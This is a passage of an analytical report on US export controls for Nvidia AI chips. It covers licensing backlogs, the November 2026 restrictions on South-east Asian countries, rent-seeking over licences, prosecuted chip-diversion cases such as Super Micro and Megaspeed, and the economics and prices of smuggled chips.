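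Buyers who expect a restriction order early, which makes a shortage worse before the rule takes effect. In April 2025 The Information reported that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of the year, shortly before the licence requirement. In the example above, if restricted countries feared a ban and ordered 35 units instead of 20, unmet demand would rise from 40 to 55 while the old rules still applied. Once the ban began, the stockpile would hide its effect for a while. Figures from just before or just after a rule takes effect are therefore a poor guide to its impact.

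Data-centre operators stockpile electricity in much the same way. A former manager of a Malaysian project told The Straits Times, in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, that to lock in the price, operators may have signed for far more power than they needed, with half reserved for future Chinese clients. In October 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said operators would have to pay for contracted electricity even if they did not use it. Some of the data centres that now look likely to be cancelled may never have had customers.

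### Waiting for a licence

There is better evidence that licensing itself delays sales, although most of it concerns exports in general. In the 2023 fiscal year BIS took an average of 38 days to decide an application and refused 2% of the 37,943 it handled, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025). By August 2025 thousands of applications were stuck, and one US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. Nvidia said on 14 July that the government had promised it licences for the H20. About two weeks later, people familiar with the matter said BIS had not issued any, even though the Commerce Secretary had confirmed that the sales would be allowed.

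The delays continued into 2026. BIS's policy is to decide within 90 days, but Sean Stein, head of the US-China Business Council, told NPR that some of the council's members had waited more than a year (WXXI News, *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags*, 2026). In a council survey that August, 95% of 31 firms selling to China reported delays. Imran Khalid's commentary *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) adds that 82% of the firms said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the delayed order. The council lobbies for these companies, the sample is small, and the survey covers industrial goods as well as chips. Nvidia chips are much harder to replace than most of those products, so the 82% probably overstates how easily chip buyers could switch.

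One current and two former BIS employees told NPR that the agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler, was personally screening every application for fear of a wrong decision. If BIS still receives about 38,000 applications a year, he would have to screen around 150 per working day, which leaves a little over three minutes for each. Kate Koren, who left the agency in January 2026, blamed the delays on staff turnover and on leaders who were unsure whether their priority was to protect technology or promote sales. In 2025 the Commerce Department defended its approach, saying it would no longer "rubber-stamp" applications that raised serious security questions. Some delay may therefore be deliberate, and a deliberate delay can have the same effect on the buyer as a refusal.

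Review policy also affects the workload. When BIS moved H200-class chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, it estimated in the Federal Register that companies would file 100 more applications a year, because firms are more likely to apply when officials might approve. Stein's members were already complaining about the queue before the November 2026 rule added buyers in five countries and many operators of foreign data centres.

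### The five newly licensed countries since 19 November 2026

A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told Dell, Supermicro and other server makers to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. According to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*, Nvidia was withholding authorisation while it worked out how to comply. It is unclear how long the pause will last, but Diario TI's *NVIDIA suspende envíos de servidores a cuatro países del sudeste asiático* cites a Wall Street Journal report that shipments should resume once Nvidia has tightened its checks on partners in the region.

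Exame's *Nvidia suspende envio de servidores de IA a 4 países* (2026) points out that the Financial Times did not mention a halt in Brazil, which faces the same licence requirement. Perhaps few orders were going to Brazil. Nvidia may also have been reacting to the smuggling investigations in South-east Asia as much as to the licence. Exame adds that the Financial Times report gives neither the number nor the value of the servers held back, so outsiders cannot tell how large the interruption is.

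Some distributors have also gone further than the rule requires, telling customers that they will not sell to anyone who rents any computing power to Chinese businesses, even below the 12 million TPP limit, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. This is the "over-compliance" that a commenter warned BIS about under the original rules. Buyers they turn away face a shortage that BIS did not order but could ease with clearer instructions. During the 90-day grace period, a cloud executive quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* complained that "no one knows how to apply for this license". BIS's target for deciding on an application is also 90 days, so even an operator that applied on the first day could wait the whole grace period for an answer.

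Lenders' caution may be doing more harm than the lack of servers. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA (*US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*) that he expects "delays of months" for new projects because lenders will not commit money until they know when the chips will arrive. Tom's Hardware reports that banks have stopped issuing about $500 million in credit to Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company with a deal to supply computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. A banker in Kuala Lumpur told The Straits Times that his institution had paused new deals and expected more clarity in three to six months.

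On 13 November, three days before BIS released the rule, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) cited banking executives who said about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled. Lenders may have expected new controls, but they also had other worries. US and Singaporean authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned, though he returned on 23 November. Two data-centre companies, DayOne and Firmus, have put plans to list their shares on hold, and another, AirTrunk, has postponed a $1.5 billion fundraising. The licence requirement may have contributed to these decisions, but nobody has shown that it caused them.

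Forecasters' predictions vary with how much they depend on Chinese customers. The former project manager, who is based in Shanghai, thinks that up to half of signed future capacity in South-east Asia "may not happen". Lee Ting Han, the official responsible for investment in the Malaysian state of Johor, expects some delays but no widespread cancellations. An analyst at RHB Investment Bank expects chip orders for Malaysian data centres already under construction or close to it to remain largely intact for six to twelve months, according to *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* in The Business Times. In Thailand, which has about 30 data centres under construction, the vice minister for commerce warned that new projects without US approval might not be finished.

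NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries* repeats an analyst's comment to The Edge Malaysia that an earlier US chip rule delayed project awards by six to seven months. It doesn't name the rule, but if the analyst meant the AI Diffusion Rule, companies put off building because of limits that BIS never enforced.

So far the effects are consistent with a shortage that moves between buyers. American companies are exempt, and *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes the result in Singapore as a "two-tier operating environment". Keppel, which has leased most of its Singapore data centres to American cloud companies, expects no significant impact. Analysts at DBS expect investment to shift towards countries and operators that face fewer regulatory hurdles. The five countries hold only about 7 to 9% of the world's operational data-centre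 capacity, and American demand for Nvidia's chips remains strong, so other buyers could probably take most of what the region does not receive. No one has yet reported where the held-up servers went.

Chinese companies are already losing access. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, abandoned a $150 million deal to rent Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Korea JoongAng Daily, citing Reuters, reported that Zhipu AI had not released a model it had planned for November and that the restrictions could delay it into 2027. Model releases are delayed for many reasons, so the abandoned deal is stronger evidence of lost access.

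### Do sales to China leave American buyers short?

Supporters of export controls make the same argument in reverse, saying that if chips are scarce, every chip sold to China is one that an American buyer does not get. This is true in the fixed-output example, where letting restricted countries buy 20 units again would leave 80 for everyone else.

In 2025 senators led by Jim Banks proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers first, and to certify that they had no backlog of American orders, before selling to China or other restricted countries. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill that October. Microsoft backed it publicly, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's cloud business supported it too. Both companies buy very large numbers of Nvidia chips and would have had priority over buyers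 in restricted countries. Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist. Congress left the act out of the final defence bill in December 2025.

Nvidia's reply holds only if there are spare chips or output can grow. If output can grow, caps can create lasting shortages, as critics of the tiers say. If it cannot, caps mostly move chips between buyers, and sales to China leave fewer chips for American customers. The claims that caps create scarcity worldwide and that sales to China take nothing from American customers are therefore consistent only if output can grow. The record of 2025 and 2026 suggests that it could not, at least within a year or two.

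How much American buyers would lose depends on which input is scarce. Nvidia's B200 contains two pieces of silicon, each about the size of the one in an H200, and TSMC makes both chips on closely related processes. If foundry capacity is the limit, making 100,000 H200s for China means about 50,000 fewer B200s, or 1.8 billion TPP. If memory is the limit, the loss is larger. An H200 has 141 gigabytes and a B200 about 180, so the memory in 100,000 H200s could supply about 78,000 B200s, or 2.8 billion TPP. The H200s provide 1.6 billion. Selling chips already in a warehouse uses no production capacity, although an American customer might still have wanted them.

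The supply certificate that BIS introduced in January 2026 is a milder version of the senators' idea. It rules out delays to American orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, including newer models. A strict reading could have blocked every sale while Nvidia's order book was full. But the rule lets the exporter allow for "normal lead times", so if customers normally wait a year, another year-long wait may not count as a delay. Compliance with the GAIN AI Act would have been easier to check, because an American company that had not received an offer could have complained.

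Few H200s reached China under these terms, at least in the first months. A senior Commerce Department official told Congress on 24 February 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold any there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee published normally confidential licensing records in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information for China* (2026). They show that BIS approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell. The tables, dated 11 May, mark these sales as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia has since said that it stopped shipping H200s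 to China despite having some licences, as Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments* reports. This implies that it shipped some, but no public figure shows how many.

The approvals could have affected American buyers if companies had used them all, but the sales made by May were too small to test the claim. The requests may also overstate Chinese demand, because a company that expects BIS to approve only part of an order has good reason to ask for more than it needs.

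### What a scarce licence is worth

A licence to buy something scarce is valuable, so firms will spend money to get one. Anne Krueger, an economist, analysed this behaviour in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), using import licences in India and Turkey. When a government limits imports, the goods sell for more than they cost abroad, and licence holders collect the difference, which economists call a rent. Some firms hire lobbyists to win licences, and others build factories they don't need because officials allocate licences by capacity. This spending produces no additional goods, so Krueger counted it as a loss on top of the ordinary cost of the restriction. She estimated the rents at about 7% of India's national income in 1964, and at about 15% of Turkey's output in 1968 from import licences alone.

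Suppose, for example, that a licence covers 75,000 chips and that each chip is worth $2,000 more to the buyer than it costs. The licence is then worth $150 million. If ten companies have an equal chance of getting it, each could rationally spend up to $15 million trying, and together they might use up the entire gain.

Nvidia, the Chinese buyer and the US government share the gain from H200 sales. Nvidia earns revenue it would otherwise lose, and the buyer gets a better chip than any it can buy at home. The government takes 25% of the sales revenue under its agreement with Nvidia, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD 2026). The government's share reduces what companies can gain by lobbying for a licence, but it also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales that it restricts on security grounds.

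Companies also have reason to lobby over the conditions attached to a licence. In early 2026 the Commerce Department showed Nvidia the terms it planned to set for H200 sales. Nvidia passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested edits, and Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, presented the Chinese companies' position on a call with US agencies that Kessler had asked him to join. This account comes from a congressional committee's summary of Teter's testimony, reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, and it is not clear whether the department accepted any of the changes. Still, the future buyers were able to comment on the terms meant to restrain them, while American companies waiting for chips had no obvious equivalent opportunity.

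Since 2022 Nvidia has spent more on lobbying in Washington than on expanding its export compliance team, according to a New York Times analysis published in The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. The comparison is approximate because the New York Times inferred the compliance spending partly from job listings and LinkedIn profiles, and Nvidia's lobbying covers other subjects too.

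Seven of the entries that EconoTimes lists are for exactly 75,000 chips, which suggests that BIS limits how many chips each applicant can buy from each supplier. ByteDance and Tencent each appear twice, once under a main company buying from Nvidia and once under a wholly owned subsidiary buying from AMD. That may be how the two groups normally buy hardware, but a limit for each applicant would give large companies a reason to apply through several subsidiaries, much as the importers Krueger described built spare factories to qualify for more licences.

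## How chips are diverted through third countries

A Chinese company that cannot get a licence for an AI chip, or does not want to wait for one, can pay a broker to buy the chip in a country where buyers do not need a licence. The broker might find or set up a company in Malaysia, which orders servers containing the chip and states in writing that it will use them itself. The manufacturer ships the servers with papers that correctly give Malaysia as the destination. A freight company then repacks the servers and sends them to China.

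Only the last shipment looks unlawful on its own, but the earlier steps can also be offences because the need for a licence depends on the final destination. To prove an offence at an earlier step, officials have to show that the people involved knew where the servers were going. Most of the public record consists of prosecutors' allegations in indictments and complaints, and only a few defendants have admitted anything.

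### Earthmade Computer

In autumn 2026 federal prosecutors in California charged Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles, with conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. They say he sent restricted hardware worth more than $300 million to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*. Prosecutors say he gave manufacturers papers that named users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where exports did not need a licence at the time, and that freight companies then moved the servers on to China.

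In one case, an American manufacturer received an order for 27 H100 servers worth about $7.6 million, and the packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, prosecutors say, an associate of Lui's told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to China. The order looked ordinary, with a buyer, a price and a permitted destination, and the manufacturer would have had to track the servers beyond Kuala Lumpur to find out whether they went elsewhere.

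In 2024 two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million, which was unusual because shipping companies normally move goods rather than buy them. The prosecutors are relying on bank records and emails, which a manufacturer cannot inspect. The newspaper could not reach Lui for comment, and the available court papers listed no lawyer for him.

### Front companies in the United States

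The declared buyer can be a U.S. company. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), Florida prosecutors say that Janford Realtor, a Tampa company, never did any real-estate business and that four people used it as a front to buy Nvidia chips from an electronics company that one of them ran in Alabama.

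The group allegedly exported 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. The A100 is the generation before the H100 and has a TPP of about 5,000, so 400 of them have the same total TPP as about 126 H100s. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. Prosecutors say the four received more than $3.89 million from China and lied about where the chips were going. The prosecutors did not explain in their announcement what first alerted investigators.

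In a similar case in Houston, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in 2025 to smuggling, and the US Attorney, Nicholas Ganjei, called it the first conviction in an AI chip diversion case, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Hao Global had been inactive for almost ten years when it began buying H100s and H200s from a North Carolina supplier in October 2024. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* adds that it operated from a vacant office suite. The supplier's safeguard was Hsu's signed acknowledgement that the chips could not leave the United States without a licence.

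Hsu bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. The first batch went to Singapore in November 2024 and then to Hong Kong. Three months later, Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta. In May 2025 an undercover agent watched workers in a New Jersey warehouse replace Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company, and agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day. Prosecutors charged two other men in related cases. They had also brought charges in Los Angeles in August 2025 over tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*.

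In a Georgia case, the sellers' checks stopped a sale. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring*, three people tried to buy 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, in the name of a Thai company. One of them certified in writing that the servers were not going to China, and later paid more than $20 million in advance. He then asked the server company to include his two associates in emails about its compliance review. The company noticed that one associate had a business based in China and that nobody from the Thai firm was copied on the emails. The chip's manufacturer could not verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale fell through. A second order, for 500 servers in the name of another Thai company, also failed.

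### Super Micro and its Thai customer

The largest prosecution concerns Super Micro, a California server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, one of its co-founders; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor who worked as a broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang had a South-east Asian company order servers as if for its own use. Prosecutors do not name the company, but Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, identifies it as OBON, based in Bangkok.

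Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to the buyer. Prosecutors allege that a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The buyer spent about $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025. Some news reports mistakenly give this total for all its orders as the value of the diverted servers. Prosecutors valued the diversion only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China.

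Prosecutors say Super Micro's own people worked against its compliance checks. As the orders grew, the company's compliance team held back shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to remove the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-centre space for everything it had ordered.

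In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say these were non-working copies and the real servers were already in China. They also say that Sun and another broker put false serial-number labels on copies before a Commerce Department inspection that December. Surveillance footage of them is some of the most direct evidence prosecutors have published.

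Reports of an October 2026 conviction in this case refer to Sun, who pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to the Reuters text in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, which seems inconsistent with the court filing that Reuters reported a month earlier. EconoTimes also reports that Sun must testify if prosecutors ask him to. His sentencing is due in September 2027.

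Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave 2 November as his trial date, but EconoTimes now lists him as due in court in May 2027, so the court has apparently moved the trial. Chang remains at large. Sun's guilty plea establishes only his own conduct, and Liaw has yet to contest the evidence at a trial.

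Super Micro is not a defendant and says the accused men deceived it. In August, after an independent review, the company said its current senior management had not known of the scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Alibaba, which Tom's Hardware names as the reported recipient, denies receiving the banned hardware.

### Cases in Taiwan and Singapore

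Taiwanese investigators searched the homes of six people and, by some accounts, Super Micro offices. The company denies there was a raid and says it gave police access to employees' computers. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people on 24 August 2026 over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. They allege that 74 of the servers entered China. The B300 is newer than any chip prosecutors have named in the American cases.

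Singapore police arrested a Chinese businessman and several Singaporeans in February 2025. HeadTopics' *Geheimniskrämer umgehen Chinas Chip-Embargo*, a German summary of a Le Monde investigation, describes two separate cases of suspected false statements about who would receive servers with Nvidia chips. The declared recipients were cloud providers in Singapore, but the servers went to Malaysia, and investigators suspect that at least one consignment went on to another country, presumably China. The Singapore inquiries have also involved Aperia, a local cloud company.

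The suspected offence in Singapore is making a false statement to the seller, so prosecutors can win without showing that the servers reached China, which is usually the hardest part to prove. In November 2026, as Singapore and Malaysia widened their inquiries, prosecutors charged a Chinese national over 917 allegedly smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

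### Megaspeed

According to Le Monde, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment in 2024 and 2025, including at least 136,000 AI chips, and became Nvidia's largest customer in South-east Asia. US senators put the purchases at more than $4.8 billion since June 2024 in a letter cited in Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). At 1.4 kilowatts each, 136,000 chips need about 190 megawatts, nearly as much as Singapore's four data-centre allocations of August 2026 combined.

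Megaspeed rented computing power outside China to large Chinese internet companies, and this was apparently lawful until November 2026. Demand from those customers could explain the scale of its purchases even if no servers entered China. Investigators want to know whether all of the chips are still where Megaspeed says they are.

US officials opened an export-control review in 2024 and later raised concerns about irregularities in Megaspeed's inventory. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to US authorities cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), while Le Monde describes a halt of several months. A company called Novagate then appeared with the same chief executive and contact address as Megaspeed. Novagate's Malaysian subsidiary bought $300 million worth of equipment with Nvidia chips in the first five months of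 2026. These links do not prove that Novagate diverted anything, but they suggest that refusing to sell to one company may not keep chips from the people who ran it.

The evidence that chips reached China comes mostly from financing documents. On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a Shanghai data centre linked to a former Megaspeed executive had a server system with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. Bloomberg had identified the chips by serial numbers in Chinese documents. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese manufacturer, traced the numbers to a shipment it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The customer had promised in writing not to divert the equipment, and Gigabyte says it does not know how the system got to Shanghai.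 Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer.

Reuters found in Chinese central bank records that companies linked to the former executive had used up to $270 million worth of AI equipment, much of it at the same address, to raise money. In another case, Bloomberg matched the serial numbers of 22 Dell servers bought for a cloud project in Singapore to a list of assets at a data centre near Shanghai.

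Serial numbers are much better evidence than the size of an order because they identify particular machines. They don't prove where the machines are, since a borrower can claim collateral it does not hold. But a borrower inventing equipment would be unlikely to list the serial numbers of servers that a manufacturer had shipped to Malaysia. Le Monde could not reconstruct the route any Megaspeed servers took to China.

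The US government confirmed in November 2026 that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation, and it blacklisted Megaspeed and several related companies later that month. The Commerce Department had begun the inquiry but, according to Observer's summary of a New York Times report, stopped its work and handed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia representatives contacted Commerce officials. The contact may not have caused the transfer, since agencies often pass cases to prosecutors when they suspect a crime.

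Malaysian police have been investigating since April 2025 whether smugglers used the country as a hub or worked through local proxies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reports that the trade ministry and customs are also checking whether Megaspeed's Malaysian unit re-exported chips it had imported. Malaysia has no specific law against physically re-exporting chips, and its trade minister has asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its customer records, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

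Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to The Indian Express, it says the allegations are "not supported by verifiable evidence", that it takes US export law extremely seriously and that the former executive left in August 2025. It has also announced an audit of its inventory.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, while the company's independent directors were investigating reports of a foreign intelligence effort aimed at him. The board had said four days earlier that it had no reason to believe national security or company secrets had been compromised. Beijing called the espionage allegations groundless. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, served as interim chief executive until Huang returned on 23 November. He testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, as KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports.

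### What the schemes have in common

Most of the American cases involve a company with no real use for the chips. Janford Realtor sold no property, and Hao Global was dormant until it started buying. Such a company gives the seller a respectable name to put on its forms. An end-user certificate records only what the buyer states, and in these cases the people who signed or prepared the papers were allegedly part of the scheme. Gigabyte's written assurance from its Malaysian customer also relied on the buyer's word.

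The money for the chips often came from someone other than the declared user. Hsu received more than $50 million from companies and individuals with ties to China, and shipping companies paid Earthmade. A supplier sees only the payment from its own customer, so it can rarely spot this sign of diversion, though investigators easily can.

Most of the goods passed through Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which needed no licence for AI chips before November 2026. Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates did need one, and neither appears in any of these cases. This would be expected if smugglers choose their routes by tier, but it could also reflect the three countries' ports and fast-growing data-centre industries, or the attention American investigators were already paying to them.

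The Florida and Houston buyers got their chips inside the United States, where any company can buy an H100 without a licence. Their case suggests that smugglers buy wherever sales are unrestricted and use a hub mainly because export papers for a shipment there do not arouse suspicion at an American port.

### Should Nvidia have noticed?

Some US officials think Nvidia ignored obvious signs of diversion. Their main example is OBON. According to Engadget, they say Nvidia should have realised that OBON did not have the 100 megawatts of data-centre space its orders required.

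The figure is plausible. At about $281,000 a server, the price in the Earthmade order, $2.5 billion would buy some 8,900 servers. With eight H100s in each, they would hold about 71,000 chips and need roughly 100 megawatts. OBON also bought newer, more expensive models, so it probably bought fewer servers, though newer chips use more power. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation, and a company using 100 of them would have been well known in the industry. Daniel Remler, who used to lead AI policy at the State Department, says he never got "a straight answer" about how South-east Asia could absorb so many chips without serving Chinese customers.

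Nvidia rejects the idea that a start-up's growth in a friendly country is suspicious. A spokesperson called it "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". The company argues that a start-up can borrow against servers and that the loans help it to secure data-centre space, so a buyer may reasonably order the hardware before it has the space. Nvidia says it follows the law as written, and nobody has charged it with helping smugglers.

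This argument has some merit. Microsoft also risked having chips that it could not plug in, and nobody suspected it of sending them to Shenzhen. Sellers who refused every customer with an unfinished building would turn away many honest ones, especially new companies in countries with little infrastructure. Sales to Thailand needed no licence at the time, so Nvidia had no general duty to ask the government first.

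But a new company's plans are harder to check than Microsoft's. Prosecutors say the conspirators forged leases to satisfy Super Micro's compliance staff, who evidently thought it mattered whether a buyer had space for the equipment. Being based in a friendly country is also weak evidence about a buyer, since Janford Realtor and Hao Global were American companies.

Nvidia cites the Georgia case as proof that its vetting works. *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, by the trade publication CRN, reports Nvidia's statement that the would-be smugglers failed its checks and received no chips from it. The complaint supports this, since Nvidia tried to confirm the Thai end user and could not. But the Super Micro scheme allegedly began in the same month as the first Georgia order, and both Georgia orders were also in the names of Thai companies. The Georgia buyers were outsiders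 who made careless mistakes, while the Super Micro buyer had allies inside the server maker who could answer compliance questions for it. Vetting that relies on the server maker's word would catch buyers like those in Georgia but miss one with that kind of help.

Nvidia had argued that Chinese buyers did not need to smuggle its chips because of Huawei's progress, according to Engadget. But in December 2026 Huang told the senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules and said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips.

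Lawmakers who had questioned him in private were unconvinced. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of "willful blindness". After hearing from Nvidia's general counsel the next day, Mast compared the company's controls to those of a maker of video-game chips, according to KIOS. These are politicians' descriptions of closed sessions, and Nvidia's internal records would be better evidence of what it knew about particular buyers.

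Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on export controls. Xinhua's *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to "comply fully" with U.S. policy* (2026) reports that Nvidia has also deployed a system, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling. A compliance officer could ask the questions that officials say Nvidia should have asked about OBON, but it is too early to know whether Nvidia will turn down large orders when the answers are poor.

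### What prosecuted cases cannot show

Prosecutors can only charge people in schemes they have discovered, and the charges come long after the trade begins. In the American cases with a known starting date, charges became public between about 14 months (Houston) and almost three years (Georgia) after the alleged trade began.

| Case | Period of the alleged trade | Made public | Charges and pleas |
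|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | From May 2023; no sale completed | March 2026 | Three people charged |
| Florida | September 2023 to November 2025 | November 2025 | Four people charged |
| Super Micro | October 2023 to December 2025 | March 2026 | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large |
| Earthmade | Includes payments in 2024 | Autumn 2026 | Lui charged |
| Houston | October 2024 to May 2025 | December 2025 | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; two others charged in related cases |

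The cases therefore provide little evidence about smuggling in late 2026, and none about how smugglers will respond to the November rule. Most of the chips involved are older models, which may reflect what smugglers could buy in 2024 more than what they can buy now.

The sample also leans towards schemes with people or companies in the United States. American police could arrest Liaw and Sun in California but not Chang, who is in Taiwan. A chain from a Taiwanese factory through a Malaysian buyer to Shanghai might involve no one the FBI can arrest. Journalists discovered the Gigabyte system by reading Chinese financing documents, which would not have existed if the buyer had paid cash.

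The public also rarely hears when a seller turns away a doubtful customer. The Georgia orders became public only because prosecutors brought charges two years later. Prosecutions can rise because smuggling has increased or because officials are looking harder, and court records alone are not enough to tell which.

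## What smuggled chips cost and how many there are

Evidence of smuggling appears in prices, customs statistics, sales listings and court records. The price gap is the difference between a chip's price where companies can buy it freely and its price where the rules restrict it. Smugglers have to cover front companies, freight and the risk of arrest from this gap, so its size determines how much risk they will accept.

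### When smuggling pays

Suppose a smuggler buys a chip for C, spends M on moving it, and can resell it for R. Officials catch the shipment with probability q. If they do, the smuggler loses the chip and a further amount L in fines, legal costs and lost business. A smuggler who looks only at average profit will go ahead if

(1 − q)R − C − M − qL > 0

The smuggler pays C and M whatever happens, receives R only if the chip gets through, and loses L only if it doesn't. Solving for q gives the highest chance of capture at which the trade still pays:

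q < (R − C − M) ÷ (R + L)

With C = 100, R = 150, M = 10 and L = 100, this is 40 ÷ 250, or 16%, so officials would have to catch about one shipment in six to make the trade unprofitable. If they raised L to 300, about one in eleven would be enough (8.9%). If L stayed at 100 but the resale price fell to 120, about one in 22 would be enough (4.5%), because each successful shipment would make a profit of only 10.

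The formula assumes that officials seize the goods, but in many of the American cases they caught people after at least some of the chips had reached China. A smuggler caught only after the sale keeps R and pays L, and in the example that trade is profitable until the chance of arrest reaches 40%. A seizure therefore deters more than a later prosecution with the same penalty. Someone who fears prison will want a better-than-average profit, which lowers the break-even chance in both cases.

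Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, reports in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. Dealers in Shenzhen also face few American penalties, which fall mostly on the people who sign for the servers in Malaysia or the United States.

### Prices in China and the United States

In June 2023 vendors in Shenzhen quoted Reuters reporters about $20,000 for a single A100, roughly double the usual price. The figures for 2024 come from large orders of H100s. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. Markups varied between two other orders listed by Epoch AI. About 2,000 chips with a manufacturer's price of $50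 million sold for $103 million, a markup of 106%, and 4,800 chips with a manufacturer's price of $180 million sold for $230 million, a markup of 28%.

Prices for the B300, which Nvidia and its partners began shipping in September 2025, are easier to follow because several news organisations asked the price of the same eight-chip server. The dollar figures below come from the sources or are converted at 7 yuan to the dollar.

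| Date | Product | Price in China | US price | China ÷ US | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | One A100 | $20,000 | About $10,000 | 2 | Reuters |
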